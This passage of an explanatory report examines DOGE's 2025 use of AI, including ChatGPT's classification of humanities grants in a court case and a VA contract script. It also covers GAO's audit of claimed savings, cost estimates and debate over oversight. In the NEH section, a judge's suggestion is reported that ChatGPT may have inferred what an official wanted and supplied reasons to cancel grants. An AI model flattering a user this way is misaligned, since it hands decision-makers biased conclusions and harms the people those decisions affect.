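The government's lawyers had suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon rejected this, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had selected the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, and the government could not identify any grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. Fox also undermined the argument by defending some of the answers in his testimony. When a lawyer asked why the Colfax documentary counted as DEI, he replied that it was "focused on a singular race".

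McMahon also suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them to satisfy him. Language models do sometimes tell users what they seem to want to hear, but nobody tested whether that happened here. The wording of the question is a simpler explanation, because almost any humanities project relates "at all" to diversity or inclusion if loose connections count.

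The ruling requires the government to withdraw the termination notices and forbids it from using them to justify spending the money elsewhere. It does not order the government to pay the grants immediately. The Authors Guild (2026), another plaintiff, said that grant holders might have to sue separately in the Court of Federal Claims to get their money. The ruling also does not stop agencies from using AI to review grants.

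The government appealed to the Second Circuit on 6 July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. In August McMahon ordered 2.5 per cent of the grant money set aside for any fees later awarded to the plaintiffs' lawyers. The appeal was still pending late that month.

### Other reported uses

Journalists reported that DOGE used AI or automated software in several other ways, mostly citing unnamed officials. These uses are much harder to assess without published code or sworn testimony.

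In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that DOGE staff had fed Education Department data into AI software to examine the department's programmes and spending. The data included personal details of people who managed grants. The department cancelled many research contracts a few days later, but there is no public evidence that the software chose them.

Later that month, NBC News reported that DOGE planned to use a language model to assess whether employees' jobs were necessary, based on their replies to Musk's email about their weekly work. No known dismissal resulted from such an assessment.

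At about the same time, *Wired* reported that DOGE engineers were working on AutoRIF, old Defense Department software for organising layoffs. Federal layoffs follow legal rules that rank employees by factors such as length of service and veteran status, so software can apply them without a language model. The report did not show that DOGE had added a language model to AutoRIF, or that DOGE's changes affected who lost their jobs.

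In May, Reuters reported that DOGE was using a customised version of Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, to analyse government data. Critics worried about privacy and Musk's conflict of interest. Reuters did not identify any decision based on Grok's output.

The tool for finding regulations to repeal came closest to having a known effect. In July the *Washington Post* described a DOGE presentation that proposed using AI to help eliminate half of all federal regulations. According to the presentation, the housing department had already used the tool to make decisions on more than 1,000 sections of its rules in under two weeks. An employee there told the newspaper that the tool had misinterpreted the law several times. After such a decision, an agency must normally still publish a proposed repeal and consider public comments before repealing a rule.

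### Which faults came from the AI?

Some of the errors reflect the limits of the models DOGE used in 2025. A more capable model could have read each VA contract in full and would have been less likely to mistake an unrelated number for the contract's value. It probably would not have labelled a history of plastics as DEI. The VA model also flagged many audit and compliance contracts despite instructions not to, which is a failure of the model rather than the prompt.

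But a better model would not have fixed the problems with the data and instructions. If a programmer supplies an outdated contract, even an excellent model will report an outdated value. The first pages of a contract don't show whether a hospital has enough staff to take over the work. Waldo Jaquith, who oversaw technology contracting at the Treasury under Barack Obama, told ProPublica that DOGE was looking for information "where it's easy to get, rather than where it's correct".

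At NEH, a more accurate model could have made part of the problem worse. McMahon's finding of discrimination rested largely on grants that ChatGPT had correctly identified as about Black, Jewish, Asian American or women's history. The fault was in cancelling grants because of their subject, and a better model would have found more grants on those subjects.

Human review probably mattered more than the choice of model. VA employees who understood the contracts could apparently reject the script's recommendations, while McDonald could not save grants he thought DOGE had misclassified.

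Nobody knows how often either tool was wrong overall. The 1,100 false values at VA concern only one piece of information about each contract, so they don't measure how many recommendations to cancel were mistaken. Journalists and plaintiffs have shown that serious errors occurred, but their examples were chosen for being striking and can't show how common such errors were. To measure the error rates, specialists would need to check a random sample of contracts and grants, including ones the tools did not flag. They would also need clear definitions of an essential contract and a DEI grant, which DOGE never provided.

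## Did DOGE make government more efficient, or more dangerous?

DOGE's supporters and critics mostly agree that it acted fast. Supporters expected speed to give the public better value for money, while critics thought DOGE was fast because it pushed aside the people who could have stopped mistakes and abuses. A GAO audit published in August 2026 shows that DOGE's claimed savings were unreliable. Estimates of DOGE's costs are also shaky, and most cover the whole administration's policies, not just DOGE's.

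### The case for efficiency

The efficiency argument is that federal decisions are delayed because they pass through many officials, each of whom can hold them up. If one leader can give the order and software can help carry it out, the delay disappears and the public gets more for its money.

Scholars who want strong, expert agencies complain about delay too. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, describes how procedures for overseeing agencies have piled up since the 1880s and now slow the government down and make it harder to understand. In his example, regulators took three years to change one number, the federal limit on fine particles in the air. They processed 700,000 public comments and published a 200-page explanation, although the law requires only a "concise general statement".

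Musk talked more about democracy than about delay when he defended DOGE in the Oval Office on 11 February 2025. The Irish Times' *Unelected Musk holds court in Trump's Oval Office* (2025) quotes him as saying, "You can't have an autonomous federal bureaucracy." OPM director Scott Kupor came closer to the efficiency argument. Talcott's *OPM chief wants to lean into AI* reports his view that the government should accept more "measured risk". In a November 2025 post that Townhall reproduced, Kupor wrote that DOGE had "catalyzed" lasting changes, such as deregulation and making efficiency "a first-class citizen". His claim is about habits, so it may take years to test.

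DOGE clearly moved fast, cancelling the humanities grants within weeks of first meeting the agency's leaders. But speed makes government more efficient only if the public gets the same services for less money, or better services for the same money. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist who directs New York University's Center for Responsible AI, thought DOGE was simply trying to make government smaller. "Their goal is not to do things better," she said in NYU Tandon's *How DOGE used AI to reshape the government in just 100 days*.

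### What the audit found

DOGE claimed $215 billion in savings on its Wall of Receipts but itemised only $110.3 billion: $61 billion from contracts, $49.2 billion from grants and a small amount from leases. It attributed the rest to categories such as asset sales, lower fraud, deregulation and workforce cuts. GAO audited the itemised part, but DOGE did not answer GAO's questions.

DOGE said it calculated contract savings by subtracting the money already committed from the contract's total value. But the total value is a ceiling that includes optional extensions the agency may never buy. If an agency has committed $4 million to a contract worth up to $10 million, this method gives a saving of $6 million, even if the agency never meant to spend the rest. GAO found that DOGE had followed its own method for only 27.5 per cent of the claimed contract savings.

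DOGE listed every contract as terminated, but only 43 per cent of the claimed savings came from contracts that agencies had wholly or partly terminated. Another $27.4 billion came from contracts with no recorded termination, though agencies had reduced some of these in other ways and USAID's records were out of date. The Air Force lowered the ceiling on one technology contract from $12.5 billion to $8.75 billion, and DOGE claimed a $4 billion saving. An official told GAO that the Air Force could raise the ceiling again if it needed the work. DOGE also claimed $1.7 billion from a contract for computer support at more than 700 military medical facilities. DOGE agreed to leave that contract alone after Defense Department officials explained the work, but the saving stayed on the website.

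GAO examined 21 defence and health contracts for which DOGE had claimed $7.5 billion in savings. Agencies had withdrawn $77.8 million of committed funds from them, about 1 per cent of the claim. Nearly two-thirds of the withdrawn money came from a Covid-19 testing contract for which DOGE had claimed no savings. The sample does not represent all contracts, and lower contract ceilings may prevent some future spending, so savings across DOGE's whole list could be well above 1 per cent of what it claimed.

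The grant figures are even harder to check. DOGE gave the same formula, but the government's public spending database does not list a total value for grants. GAO tried three other formulas and could reproduce DOGE's figures for only 4 per cent of the claimed savings. GAO said the available data could not show whether the grant savings were too high or too low, so ABC News' *DOGE’s claim of $110B in savings was vastly inflated* (2026) goes further than GAO did.

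GAO could check the leases properly, because the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's landlord, keeps its own records.

| Lease savings | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Total on DOGE's website | 113.0 |
| Actual sum of the 264 leases listed there | 53.5 |
| Part of that sum from 108 leases that GSA was already ending before DOGE existed | 15.3 |
| Part that GSA's records did not support, mostly from leases it had decided to keep | 7.3 |
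| GAO's figure for the savings | 31.8 |

The last figure is slightly higher than the subtractions would give, probably because some leases had more than one problem. It is about 28 per cent of DOGE's total and leaves out moving costs and penalties for leaving early. DOGE had listed 679 leases in March 2025, worth about $400 million, but removed 415 of them after agencies asked to keep their offices. One building's owner refused to let GSA withdraw its termination notice, so GSA had to sign a new five-year lease costing over $1.5 million more per year. That mistake will cost at least $7.5 million, almost a quarter of the savings GAO found.

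### Why higher spending does not settle the question

Some critics, including the left-wing news site Common Dreams, pointed out that government spending was higher in 2025 than in earlier years despite Musk's cuts. GAO's figures show that the spending DOGE was reviewing also rose. Federal commitments on contracts, grants and leases went from $1.97 trillion in fiscal year 2024 to $2.04 trillion in 2025.

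DOGE could have saved money even though spending rose, because spending might otherwise have risen faster. The 2025 fiscal year also began nearly four months before DOGE did. To measure the savings, an auditor would have to estimate what agencies would have spent without DOGE, and nobody has done that for the whole government.

The rise in spending shows that DOGE fell far short of Musk's original targets. It is also consistent with how federal budgets work. An agency that cancels a contract can often spend the money on something else, so taxpayers save only if the money goes unspent or Congress takes it back. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, for example, cut more than $28 million from a contract for financial software, then paid the same company $27.4 million under a new contract to finish the same work.

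### What the cuts cost

The best-known estimate of DOGE's cost is $135 billion, from the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that promotes a better civil service and has criticised the cuts. Rogelberg reports in *DOGE’s mass federal workforce cuts may cost taxpayers $135 billion* that the Partnership's chief executive, Max Stier, started from the annual federal payroll of $270 billion and judged that dismissals, rehiring, paid leave and lost productivity had cost about half that amount. Stier knows the civil service well, but he made this rough estimate in April 2025, only three months into the cuts. The White House dismissed such criticism as "falsehoods".

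A year later the Partnership published a more detailed estimate of $165.6 billion, this time for the cost to the whole economy. Government Executive's *Trump’s federal workforce changes cost the economy more than $165.6B, analysis finds* (2026) explains how its researchers reached the two largest parts:

- **Lost research and other grants, $94.6 billion.** They multiplied the unspent money from cancelled grants by 2.56, because an earlier study had found that each dollar spent by the National Institutes of Health produced $2.56 of economic activity.
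- **Disengaged employees, $53.2 billion.** They combined a survey of federal staff with a finding by the polling company Gallup that a disengaged employee costs an employer about 34 per cent of their salary.

Both methods probably exaggerate the effect of the cuts. More than three-quarters of the grant losses come from the Environmental Protection Agency, whose grants may not produce the same return as medical research. The calculation also seems to count every disengaged employee, including those who would have been disengaged anyway. The Partnership for Public Service itself attributes $11 billion of the total to the government shutdown of autumn 2025, which DOGE did not cause.

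In *The $21.7 Billion Blunder* (2025), Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations used news reports and public documents to try to estimate how much DOGE itself wasted in its first six months. The largest costs they counted were $14.8 billion paid to employees who took deferred resignation and $6.1 billion paid to people whom agencies had dismissed or put on leave. Smaller costs included $155 million of staff time spent on Musk's weekly emails and $110 million of food and medicine that spoiled in warehouses.

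DOGE bears more responsibility for these costs than for most of the Partnership's because, according to Government Executive, Musk devised the deferred resignation offer. But the payments also reduced the payroll, so it is misleading to count them all as waste. Stier's figures imply average pay of about $117,000. If the 129,000 people who left this way were not replaced, the government would save about $15 billion a year and recover the cost in roughly a year. It would take longer if agencies hired contractors to do the work or if many of these people would have left anyway. FedManager's *Deferred Resignation Price Tag Tops $11 Billion* reports that at least ten agencies later rehired people who had taken the offer.

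Even the amount paid is uncertain. Public Citizen's *Trump’s $11 Billion Resignation Program* (2026) estimates it at $11.1 billion to $15.1 billion, while the Partnership's figure is $4.5 billion.

The payroll savings also don't include the value of the lost work. Tax auditors are the clearest example because they bring in more money than they cost. Rogelberg also describes an estimate by the Budget Lab at Yale that losing 22,000 tax agency employees would cost the government $8.5 billion in net revenue in 2026 and nearly $198 billion over ten years. If that estimate is even roughly right, the losses at one agency could cancel out much of what the government saved on salaries.

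### Deaths from the aid cuts

The most serious harm came from the cuts to foreign aid. The Center for Global Development (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated the resulting deaths by dividing the fall in spending by the assumed cost of saving a life, which was $3,457 through health programmes and $17,837 through humanitarian aid. It found that the cuts may have caused between 500,000 and 1,000,000 deaths in a year. The range is wide mainly because the Center compared spending with both 2023 and 2024, when aid levels differed. It called all such figures "guesswork" without better data from the countries concerned, but had "little doubt many people have died".

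*Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions* (Cavalcanti, de Sales and colleagues, 2025) gives a much larger figure of about 14 million additional deaths by 2030, with a range of 8.5 million to 19.7 million. The forecast is based on a comparison of death rates in 133 countries that received different amounts of USAID money between 2001 and 2021. It assumes that USAID's funding falls by 83 per cent in 2025 and then ends altogether. That assumption now looks too pessimistic, at least for health. The Center reports that the global health budget for 2025 lost only $500 million of its $10 billion, and that Congress seemed likely to protect most of the money for 2026. *Impact of two decades of humanitarian and development assistance* (2026) projects up to 22.6 million deaths, but this covers cuts by all donor countries.

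DOGE was only partly responsible for these deaths, and nobody can say what share it caused. Trump suspended foreign aid on his first day, and Rubio announced the cancellations. By late 2025, the Center thought spending was falling mainly because the government was making so few new awards. But DOGE staff controlled USAID's payment systems and helped dismantle the agency, which made it much harder to deliver the aid officials wanted to keep.

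### The case that DOGE was dangerous

People who argue that DOGE made government more dangerous see officials' ability to delay as a safeguard. Officials who can hold up a decision can also refuse an unlawful order or point out a mistake. A leader who needs thousands of people to carry out a policy has to keep most of them willing. If AI lets a few people do the work, the leader can ignore everyone else. Abuse also becomes harder to detect if those few people control records from many agencies and nobody outside the group knows who gives the orders.

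DOGE's record supports the claim that officials are a useful check. The Defense Department officials who explained their medical computer contract saved DOGE from a serious mistake, and so did the agencies that asked to keep their offices. At the humanities endowment, DOGE overruled the acting chairman and went ahead with cancellations that a court later found unlawful. These cases also count against the efficiency argument, since some of the delay DOGE wanted to remove came from people who knew what the money was for.

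The evidence that AI replaced officials is weaker. ChatGPT let two people sort the humanities grants, a job that would once have taken a larger team. But DOGE's power came from Trump's backing and its access to government computer systems. It took over USAID without any known help from AI, and about two million civil servants were still doing the government's daily work in 2026.

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders also blame people more than the technology. In *DOGE's Flops Shouldn't Spell Doom for AI in Government* (Schneier on Security, 2025), they argue that AI's effects depend on the choices of those who use it. They criticise DOGE's deregulation tool, but still want governments to use AI for better purposes.

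The problem of hidden authority is well documented. House Oversight Democrats report that the administration argued DOGE was not an "agency" and so did not have to release documents under the Freedom of Information Act. A district court rejected this, and the government appealed. If DOGE's papers count as presidential records, the public may have to wait up to twelve years after the administration ends to see them. DOGE's central office also had no inspector general of its own. The House staff are political opponents of Trump, but GAO met similar obstacles. By the end of March 2025, DOGE had removed identifying details for USAID's contracts from the Wall of Receipts, and GAO could trace about half of them only because it had already downloaded the data.

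The House staff also accuse DOGE employees of breaking security rules when they used Social Security data, and say they may have misled agency leaders and courts about it. Combining data from several agencies makes such breaches more serious, because someone with access can build a fuller profile of a person than one agency's files would allow. But careless or unlawful access does not prove that anyone used the data against political opponents.

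### Does winning an election justify DOGE's power?

Musk answered critics by arguing that DOGE made the government more democratic. "The people voted for major government reform," he said, as quoted by The Washington Times (2025). On this view, voters can remove a president but not a career official, so an official who blocks the president's policy is blocking the voters. The Supreme Court has since moved some way towards this position. Caputo explains that its June 2026 ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* ended Congress's power to protect the heads of independent agencies from being fired by the president. He thinks this makes it clearer whom to hold responsible, but he worries that the Court's recent decisions will leave the government less capable.

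Musk had a good point about unelected officials, but it did not justify everything DOGE did. Voters also elect Congress, which decides how much agencies may spend and on what. Musk said in the same Oval Office remarks that the public's elected representatives included the Senate and the House, according to the transcript in Rev's *Trump and Musk on Federal Workforce*. A president can claim an electoral mandate to tell officials to carry out the law differently, but one who lets advisers cancel what Congress has funded is overriding other elected representatives.

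To hold officials accountable, voters also need to know who made the decisions. The administration told the public that Musk was in charge of DOGE but told the courts that he was not. Voters could still hold Trump responsible for the results as president, but he cannot run for a third term, so they can punish only his party.

### Could AI make government easier to inspect?

Caputo replies more hopefully to the danger argument. He thinks AI could help agencies handle huge numbers of claims and comments, while courts, Congress and the public use it to examine the agencies' decisions. Agencies would have to keep a file on each AI system, recording its purpose, tests and later versions. If a new version changed how an agency applied a rule, the agency would have to follow the procedure for changing the rule. Judges would give more weight to decisions by agencies that had properly audited their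 systems.

The humanities case gives this idea some support. Because DOGE used ChatGPT, the court could read the exact question and the reason given for each grant. An official who skimmed the same list and crossed out titles might have left no record. But the plaintiffs had to sue to get these documents, and a judge had to force the government to hand them over. Caputo's proposals would require agencies to keep such records from the start, but no government has tried them in full.

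### Is a reversal a year later an effective check?

Defenders of DOGE can also point out that the courts could still check it. Judges ordered agencies to take back dismissed workers, blocked some of DOGE's plans and ruled against it in the humanities case. If courts can undo unlawful decisions, a fast executive may be less dangerous than critics fear.

How easily a court can reverse a cut depends on what was cut. An agency can cancel a lease termination within months, usually at little cost, but restoring jobs is harder. One of the orders to reinstate probationary workers covered 24,000 people, according to Brookings' *How will we know if DOGE is succeeding*. The Partnership estimates that the government spent nearly $444 million keeping more than 20,000 dismissed workers on paid leave before higher courts overruled these orders.

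The humanities ruling came thirteen months after DOGE cancelled the grants, and it did not order the government to pay them. By then a researcher may have taken another job, or a museum may have dropped an exhibition. If a ruling took a year, people who lost HIV treatment or food aid could die before it came.

Late rulings can still deter future officials, especially if they make clear what the law forbids. But the deterrent is weak when the people responsible have already left and face no personal penalty. Congress can act faster, as it did in November 2025 when it voided recent layoffs, but in DOGE's first weeks Fortune (2025) described it as "proving little match" for Musk's team. GAO published its audit of the savings a month after DOGE's formal end. To prevent irreversible harm, someone must be able to stop a decision before it takes effect. In 2025 that was usually an official inside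 the agency or a judge willing to issue an emergency order.
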